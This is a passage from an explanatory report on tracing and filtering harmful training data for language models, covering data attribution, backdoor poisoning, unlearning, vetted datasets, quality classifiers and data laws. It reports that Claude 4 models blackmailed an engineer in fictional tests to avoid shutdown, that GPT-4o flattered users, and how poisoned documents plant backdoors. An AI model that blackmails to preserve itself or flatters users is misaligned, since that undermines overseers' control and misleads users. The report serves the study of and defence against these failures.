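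Ilyas and Engstrom tested the scores by removing a random 1% of the data, retraining, and comparing the predicted loss with the actual loss. They repeated this for many random removals. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes similar tests at four stages of training on web and mathematical text, with 48 removals at each stage. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual loss, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

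| Method | Training | Data removed | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Image classifier | Random 1% | 0.96 |
| Best older method | Image classifier | Random 1% | 0.25 |
| MAGIC | Fine-tuning of Gemma-2B | Random 1% | 0.97 |
| Older methods | Fine-tuning of Gemma-2B | Random 1% | About 0 |
| Method in *MathaMAGICal* | Three of the four stages | Random 1% | 0.99 |
| Method in *MathaMAGICal* | Stage at which the skill first appeared | Random 1% | 0.86 |
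| LoGRA, tested in *LoRIF* | GPT-2 small | One example | 0.36 |

The predictions in *MathaMAGICal* were worst while the model was acquiring the skill, which is when a developer would most want to know what was responsible. MAGIC's predictions also became less accurate as the removals grew to 20% of the data, as did those of the formula for the average.

Tracing one behaviour with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as the original training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, this would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million, compared with $2.75 million to retrain it once. A developer with a single suspect source would do better to retrain without it. MAGIC makes more sense when there is no suspect, because one calculation scores every document. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computing needed to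 study many behaviours by running the calculation on a few well-chosen mixtures of them, then reconstructing the score for each. The largest language model they used had only 92 million parameters.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that giving one document slightly more weight must not change the result abruptly. Developers may have to change their usual training methods to achieve this. One workaround is to start the analysis a few hundred steps into training, but then MAGIC can't detect anything the model learned earlier.

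Random removals are a fairly easy test, since the documents someone adds to plant a backdoor all do the same thing. Deleting any one of the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack would probably change little, so adding up their individual scores could badly underestimate the effect of deleting them all. The poisoned documents might still rank above the clean ones, which is enough to find them, but a test with random removals can't show whether they do. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) adds that retraining results vary by chance, so a method that agrees with them more closely isn't necessarily better at finding the right documents.

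### Searching for matching text

If a developer has the training data, searching it for the words of the model's answer takes far less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that does this across trillions of training tokens. Its index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Each step of a search can halve the remaining list, so searching 15.1 trillion tokens takes only about 44 steps. The tool looks for the longest word-for-word matches, then ranks the documents containing them by how many distinctive words each shares with the answer.

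A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. The tool also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first.

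Text search is still the best tool for some bad sources. Anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can find the poisoned documents with one search, because clean text almost never contains the trigger. Searching for a common mistake will find many of the pages that state it, but will miss those that word it differently. Search would not help with the number lists that made models prefer wolves, because the lists never mentioned wolves.

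### Goblins and blackmail

Developers have published few accounts of tracing a released model's odd behaviour to its training. The most detailed is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, mostly in metaphors. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they used the word about 78 times as often as other responses did.

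OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. As mentions of goblins increased in Nerdy answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI thinks the habit spread further when it reused the model's own answers as fine-tuning data, and it found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5.

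OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, which would have been the ideal test. The evidence is still strong, because several independent comparisons point to the same reward. OpenAI was also lucky that the habit involved a word it could count, since a bias like the one in *Phantom Transfer* leaves no such word.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The team considered whether its own training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and hardly covered situations in which the model could use tools. They think that in those situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, much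 of it probably from science fiction.

The team based its explanation on training experiments and did not trace the behaviour to particular documents. Training on documents about how Claude should behave, together with stories about well-behaved AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But good stories might have helped even if bad ones had not caused the blackmail. Claude also behaved worse when the test gave the AI another name, and this result fits the team's explanation better.

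### Retraining or correcting the model

The quickest response to a bad update is to return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. If the bad source entered late in training, a developer can also restart from a copy of the model saved before that stage and repeat the rest of the training without it. Removing a source from the early pretraining data this way would require repeating nearly the full run.

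Many developers will simply correct the data for the next model. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also checked words for other animals and found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had to add an instruction to its coding tool to limit mentions of goblins.

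The remaining option is to keep training the finished model on corrected examples. This can take little data, but the results depend heavily on the choice of examples. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI resisted temptations like those in the tests, which lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset of this kind, with about 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%. A dataset of only 3 million tokens, in which users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the larger one.

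The advice dataset may also have fixed more of the underlying problem. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Training a model on situations that resemble a test can therefore stop the test from detecting the underlying problem.

### Unlearning

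Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain documents had never been in its training data. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), exact unlearning must produce the same distribution of models as retraining without those documents. A developer can achieve this by dividing the data among several models and saving copies during training. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the models that used it, each from a copy saved before it reached that document. According to the survey, this takes too much computation for large language models. The method also works poorly for a source with many pages. If a developer divides the data among 20 models at random, 250 poisoned pages will almost certainly affect all of them. Keeping each website's pages together would help, but only if the attacker used few websites.

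Approximate unlearning allows a small difference from retraining. For every set S of possible models, it requires

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^c × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged, where c and δ are small. The influence function suggests one way to do this, which is to shift the parameters by H⁻¹g_z/N. For the 100 numbers, this gives a mean of 4.00, when the correct answer is 3.99. For language models, a common approach is to take training steps that raise the loss on the unwanted text, along with ordinary steps on other text to preserve the model's remaining abilities. Such a method usually comes without a proof that c and δ are small, so researchers have to test whether the knowledge has gone or the model has merely stopped showing it.

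Later training often restores knowledge that a model was made to unlearn. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made a Llama model with 3 billion parameters unlearn part of a question dataset, then fine-tuned it on 10% or 30% of the forgotten items. The model recovered much of its accuracy on the other forgotten items too. It could hardly have learned those from the fine-tuning data, so the original knowledge must still have been there. Even fine-tuning on harmless data brought back forgotten knowledge in most of the unlearned models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports the same problem and attributes it mainly to syntax.

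Newer methods have not solved this. The method in *BLADE* (2026) clearly outperformed its rivals immediately after unlearning, but both it and a leading rival did worse after one pass of training on the forgotten text. This test is less informative, because any model can learn a text by training on it. *CATA* (2026) describes image classifiers that partly regained the ability to recognise an unlearned category after researchers made them unlearn others. Rathi and Radford found that the effect of leaving text out from the start generally lasts longer than that of unlearning, although by their measure the advantage of document filtering was small.

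Training on correct examples is a better remedy for mistaken advice about brakes than unlearning, and if the advice came back after later training, ordinary questions would reveal it. A backdoor that came back would be much harder to notice. A developer who has removed one should therefore keep a record of the trigger and test the model with it after each later stage of training, though this is impossible once other people fine-tune their own copies.

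## Could a model be trained on vetted sources alone, and who would vet them?

Bad sources are hard to trace after training, so a developer might prefer to start with an empty dataset and add only text that passes a test. Researchers have tried this with two fairly simple tests: whether a text is free for anyone to use, and whether it dates from before a certain year. Their results give some idea of the drawbacks of vetting and how much unwanted text still gets through.

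### How much vetted text there is

Developers train current models on far more text than anyone has vetted. The larger of the two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained on 33 trillion tokens. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected what they believed to be the largest set of openly licensed text, which came to about 460 billion tokens after cleaning. Collections limited by date are even smaller. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used English text from before 1931, and Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used English text from 1700 to 1913.

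| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Training data of Qwen3, a Chinese model | 36 trillion |
| Training data of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model | 33 trillion |
| Pretraining data of the largest K2-Horizon model | 15.1 trillion |
| Common Pile, after cleaning | 0.46 trillion |
| English from before 1931 (Levine and colleagues) | 0.26 trillion |
| English from 1700 to 1913 (Luo and colleagues) | 0.054 trillion |

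Other languages have much less. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of Polish from before 1918 with 3.1 billion words.

A developer would need about 72 passes through the Common Pile to train on 33 trillion tokens, but returns diminish after about four passes. Four passes would give 1.84 trillion tokens, enough for a model with 92 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. But developers now often use far more tokens per parameter. The Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, for example, trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter.

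The supply is growing. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the Common Pile dates from after 2020, and Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text.

A compromise is to save the strictest selection for the end of training. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that trained on 10 trillion tokens of mixed text. Its developers then filtered the same data again with a much higher threshold and trained the model on another trillion tokens from what was left. This gives the best text more weight, but the model has still learned from everything in the first stage.

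### A model trained on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues accepted a text only if it was in the public domain or its owner had allowed anyone to use, change and share it. They drew on 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia, computer code and transcripts of YouTube videos.

Even this test took a lot of manual work. People often repost copyrighted work under a free licence that they have no right to grant, and the team left out three well-known sources because it could not trust their licence information. To find web pages, the team searched 52 of Common Crawl's archives for Creative Commons licences, a standard set of free licences. But a page may carry such a licence for a single photograph, so the team checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those that had licensed all their content. It also hand-picked more than 2,000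 YouTube channels. The team concedes that some wrongly labelled text may still have got through.

The sources still contained plenty of useless text. Cleaning and deduplicating one group of small wikis cut it from 437.5 gigabytes to 13.7.

The team trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens from the collection, with many sources repeated six times. The table compares its scores, in percentages, with those of Meta's first Llama model, which had the same size and amount of training but learned from unlicensed text, and Qwen3, which trained on 36 times as many tokens.

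| Test | Comma | Llama 1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects | 42.4 | 34.8 | 77.0 |
| Short programs, ten tries each | 36.5 | 19.9 | 94.5 |
| What happens next in everyday situations | 62.6 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Common sense about physical objects | 70.8 | 77.2 | 78.2 |
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 71.3 |

Comma was about as good as Llama 1 on average. It was better at exams and programming and clearly worse at everyday knowledge, probably because the collection contains few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sports. The collection lacks both pages like the hobbyist's page on brakes and the pages that would correct them.

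In a second run, the team went through the same mixture twice, for a total of two trillion tokens, so some sources appeared up to 16 times. The model's average score was 57.4, between Llama 2 (55.8) and an early DeepSeek model (58.8) with similar training budgets. Vetting therefore caused little loss in performance at this scale. Nobody has enough vetted text to test whether this holds at 33 trillion tokens.

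A free licence also doesn't make a text true. The collection includes answers from public forums, chat logs and Wikipedia, where almost anyone can write. It also includes readers' comments from a recipe site, except those the team identified as automatically generated. Its news sources include fact-checking sites but also Tasnim, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards. News makes up less than 0.04% of the training mixture, so the effect is tiny, but someone who wants to influence models can easily put a free licence on propaganda.

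### Models that know nothing after 1930, or nearly nothing

Selecting sources by date is simpler than selecting them by licence, because nobody has to interpret a date. Researchers have several uses for models with an early cutoff, such as testing whether they can predict later events, which they can't simply be remembering.

Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They trained a second model with the same design and amount of computing on modern web text. Talkie did worse on average, but removing questions that assumed later knowledge closed about half the gap. The two models had similar basic language and number skills. Given a few examples, talkie could write very simple programs in Python, a language that appeared about 60 years after its training text ends.

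Part of the remaining gap comes from bad transcription. All of the text came from paper, and the usual scanning software makes many mistakes. Models trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised the figure to about 70%. Newer transcription systems are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts that the dataset is meant to exclude.

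Luo and colleagues had less text and got a weaker model. Their 7.24-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on easy school science questions, compared with 55.8% for talkie and 77.4% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters. However, some tests put it at an unfair disadvantage. When the team rewrote questions about everyday situations in the style of about 1800, its score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern model's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

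Later facts leaked into both models. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but an early version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the released version also contains some about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues measured the leaks by asking several historical models about 1,744 events from before and after their cutoffs. One version of their own model showed some knowledge of 0.6% of the later events. That seems very low, but the model also failed to recall most of what it was allowed to know, and showed some knowledge of only 20.3% of the earlier events. If it recalled leaked events equally well, the share of later events in its training data would be about

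0.6 / 20.3 ≈ 3%

This estimate is crude. The true share could be lower, because some of the apparent knowledge may be guesswork, or higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents than permitted ones.

The team traced two of the leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the same fault in the library records. The recorded date was the year of printing for a book but could be the founding year for a journal, so volumes printed decades after 1913 could pass the filter if their journal was founded before then. If vetting by date fails because of an ambiguous entry in a university library's catalogue, without anyone trying to deceive the filter, vetting for accuracy will presumably fail more often.

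Post-training can also introduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues had Claude rate talkie's answers, and after this training an early version wrote in the numbered lists typical of websites. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing an answer in the training examples only if nearly all its words, apart from a short list of common ones such as "the", came from one historical passage. Modern models still helped to write and select the questions.

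### Text written by a trusted model

A developer who runs short of vetted text can have a model write more. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Microsoft, 2023) describes a small model, phi-1.5, that trained mostly on machine-written textbooks and did about as well on common-sense tests as models five times its size. Microsoft said a later model in the series, phi-3, was weak on trivia because of its small size.

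Machine-written text still needs vetting, because the model that writes it has usually learned from the open web. The text can repeat a mistake about brake pads, or pass on a hidden preference like those in *Phantom Transfer*. Kandpal and colleagues left such text out of the Common Pile for a similar legal reason, because it isn't clear that anyone can put a free licence on what a model writes if it learned from unlicensed text.

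### Reliable sites block crawlers more often

Curators can select only from what crawlers collect, and reliable publishers increasingly keep crawlers out. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit which pages, though compliance is voluntary.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. They classified the sites using ratings from the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check, and used old copies of the files to see how the rules had changed.

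| Share of sites that exclude | Reputable news | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| At least one AI crawler, September 2023 | 23% | 4.6% |
| At least one AI crawler, May 2025 | Nearly 60% | 9.2% |
| Common Crawl's crawler, September 2023 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Common Crawl's crawler, May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |

We can estimate how this changes what is left. Suppose that a tenth of all news sites spread misinformation. At the rates of May 2025, a crawler that obeyed the rules could visit 51.7% of the reputable sites and 96.9% of the others, so the share of misinformation sites among those it visited would be

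(0.1 × 0.969) / (0.1 × 0.969 + 0.9 × 0.517) ≈ 17%

This calculation counts sites rather than pages, and a filter may later discard many of the worst ones. But it means a developer who does nothing gets a worse mixture each year, even if no site's content gets worse.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check what crawlers collected or what was in any training set. They cite earlier work in which the main AI crawlers that claim to follow the rules generally did so. Some sites also block crawlers outright, whatever their file contains, and here the difference between reputable and misinformation sites is less clear. About a quarter of each kind blocked a visitor that called itself ClaudeBot, one of Anthropic's crawlers, while 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites blocked one that called itself Anthropic-AI.

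The effect on training is probably greatest for recent events. Developers still have older articles in Common Crawl's archives, but they may have no reliable report of something that happened last month. The audit of chatbots and the Pravda network suggested that propaganda does best where reliable coverage is missing. A publisher that blocks crawlers creates a similar gap in the training data, even if it has covered the story well. A large company can pay the publisher for access, but most open projects can't afford to.

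### What quality classifiers favour

The web has far too many sites for people to vet them all. In a sample of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (*Organize the Web*, 2025) found about 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million smaller ones. At ten minutes per site, one person working full time could check the larger sites in about a year and a half, but the smaller ones would take about 1,200 years.

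Developers use quality classifiers, which reproduce the preferences of whoever chose their training examples. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a popular dataset, was trained on a Llama model's ratings of how educational each page was. The DCLM classifier of Li and colleagues gives higher scores to assistant-style answers and forum explanations.

To find out what these classifiers select, Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They then selected pages to match the educational classifier's mix of topics and formats, without using its scores for individual pages. This gave up to 84% of the classifier's benefit, so most of the apparent quality filtering was selection for certain topics and formats. The same method gave much less of the DCLM classifier's benefit, so that classifier must also select for something else.

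Which pages to prefer depends on the test. To do well on exam questions, a model needed more pages on science, history and health. To predict what happens next in everyday situations, it needed more on home, hobbies, fashion and beauty, and many more tutorials. The table shows how models with a billion parameters scored after training on 29 billion tokens chosen in different ways.

| How the team chose the pages | Exam questions | Everyday situations | Average of nine tests |
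|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules and no duplicates | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Also the educational classifier | 34.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| The same, with a mix of topics and formats to suit both tests | 34.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |

The educational classifier made the model better at exams and slightly worse at everyday situations. A developer who looked only at exam scores would not notice the loss. Setting the mix of topics first, then choosing the best pages within each topic, more than recovered the loss. This method would also make a tutorial on brakes more likely to be selected, but it would not check the advice.

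In *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Saada and colleagues (2025) found that filtering with such classifiers improved benchmark scores but did not necessarily make models better at predicting the high-quality texts the classifier had learned to look for. They explain that the classifier also gives some of those texts low scores, so it in effect filters its own examples.

A filter can also exclude writing by or about particular groups of people. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a cleaned copy of Common Crawl whose makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The filter removed about 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in White-aligned English. It also removed many harmless pages about gay and lesbian people.

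A more sophisticated filter can have similar faults. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues tested a copy of the GPT-3 quality classifier on articles from American school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. On other texts, its scores did not match how factual they were. Casper and colleagues still list such bias among the unsolved problems of curation, along with filtering mistakes and the difficulty of covering many languages.

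Because of these biases, a single false-positive rate can be misleading. A filter that wrongly discards 8% of good pages overall may discard 6% from one group of writers and 40% from another, losing much of what the second group knows.

### Letting each model filter data for the next

If people can't read everything and small classifiers judge by style, a developer might use a full-sized language model as the judge. Young (2025), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes doing this repeatedly. The developer trains a model, has it score every document against written principles, removes the documents that fail, and trains a new model on the rest. The new model then filters the data again. If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after n rounds is

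(1 − p)^n

The fraction caught can also vary between rounds. If the first round catches 80% and the second catches half of the rest, 10% remains. Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter data for Llama 3, but nobody seems to have tested several deliberate rounds. Young's paper has no experiments.

The formula assumes that each round has an independent chance of catching a bad document. In practice, a document that passes one model will probably pass a similar one, especially after the second model has trained on it. Repeated rounds also remove more of the good documents. If each round wrongly removes 5% of them, only 77% are left after five rounds.

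Young also offers a lower limit on how much useful text survives:

share of useful documents kept ≥ 1 − S × B/U

Here S is the share of harmful documents removed, B is the number of documents that are both harmful and useful, and U is the number of useful ones. The limit doesn't always hold. Suppose there are 100 harmful documents and 100 useful ones, with 10 documents in both groups. A filter that removes only those 10 has an S of 10%, so by the formula at least 99% of the useful documents should survive, but only 90% do. A filter that also removes harmless documents by mistake can do worse. The proof is valid only if the filter removes no harmless documents and removes useful harmful documents no more often than other harmful ones.

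Another worry is that training a model on clean text will make it a worse judge of bad text, because it will have had no examples to learn from. Young expects harmful text to stand out to such a model as unusual. That may be true of insults and threats, since adding 4chan posts to the training data barely helped Li, Chen and colleagues' models to recognise toxic text. Poison that resembles ordinary text would not stand out to a model trained on clean text or to one trained on unfiltered text.

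The proposal's main attraction is that people can read the resulting dataset, which is much easier than interpreting a model's internal numbers. Reading a few thousand random documents would give a good estimate of how much useless or plainly wrong text was left, but would almost certainly miss the few that plant a backdoor.

In June 2025 Elon Musk announced a more drastic plan. His company xAI would use its model Grok to rewrite all human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then train a new model on the result. He argued that models trained on uncorrected data contain far too much garbage. There is some evidence for rewriting, since Maini and colleagues made models safer by rewriting harmful web pages. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the plan to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and accused Musk of wanting to make history agree with his own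 opinions.

The plan would have a technical problem even if the owner were impartial. A single rewriter would correct many of the web's scattered mistakes, but it would repeat its own mistakes in every document on the subject, and Krestnikov's models could not distinguish consistent errors from the truth.

### Laws on training data

China has the most direct rule about which sources a developer may use. Under its technical requirements for generative AI services, issued in 2024 and made a national standard in 2025, a developer must check each source and reject any with more than 5% illegal or harmful content. Staff must also inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and at least 96% must pass.

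A sample of 4,000 documents is enough to catch a source that is bad throughout, but it is useless against a careful attacker. If 250 documents in a million are poisoned, the sample contains one of them on average, and the test allows 160 failures. The rule also defines harmful content to include political categories, such as threats to state power and national unity, so it can exclude accurate reporting along with falsehoods.

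The European Union and California require disclosure instead. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, the summary should name the large public datasets and list the top 10% of websites by the amount of text collected, with a shorter list for small companies. California's AB 2013 law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their datasets online, including the sources or owners, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether they used synthetic data.

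A reader could use such summaries to check whether a large source, such as a propaganda network's main site or a major newspaper, was included. But a site with 250 poisoned pages would probably be too small to appear, and the template doesn't show which of a site's pages remained after filtering. Neither law requires a developer to publish the data itself or to show that a source is accurate.

Technical standards may eventually provide better records of where data comes from. The C2PA standard, which several large technology and media companies support, attaches a signed history to a file, mainly for pictures, video and sound. Anyone can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since, which would have been useful for the image datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied. However, a signature doesn't show that the content is true, and most web text has none.

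### What an outsider can check

When disclosure is voluntary, developers often reveal less about a new model's pretraining than they did about its predecessor's. *What Carries Forward?* scored 41 models or groups of models on 24 questions about their pretraining, such as where the data came from and how the developers processed it. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Meta's report on the first Llama named the data sources and gave the share of each, but its reports on later versions described the data only in broader terms.

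Models with openly available training data and code scored 16.1 on average, compared with 5.2 for models released with weights alone. Even so, only three of the 41 gave an adequate breakdown of their data by subject or type of source, and only two did so by language. The scoring gave no credit for partial answers, so a developer that failed a requirement may still have published some of the information.

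Filtering is hard to judge from outside for the same reason. Casper and colleagues compared studies in which filtering removed dangerous knowledge with one in which it had little effect on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. They could not confidently explain the difference, partly because developers often don't report how much data they filtered or how much computing power the filtering took.

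When a developer publishes the training data, as Kandpal and colleagues did, anyone can search it for a suspicious page, count the pages from a given site, or train a second model without them. When only the model is public, an outsider can test whether it reproduces a particular article or contains information it should not. Levine and colleagues released talkie without its training data, although all of it is supposed to be out of copyright. The programmer Willison (2026) hoped they would publish the data later. Anyone can discover that talkie produces information about the United Nations, but only its developers can search the training data for the source of that information.
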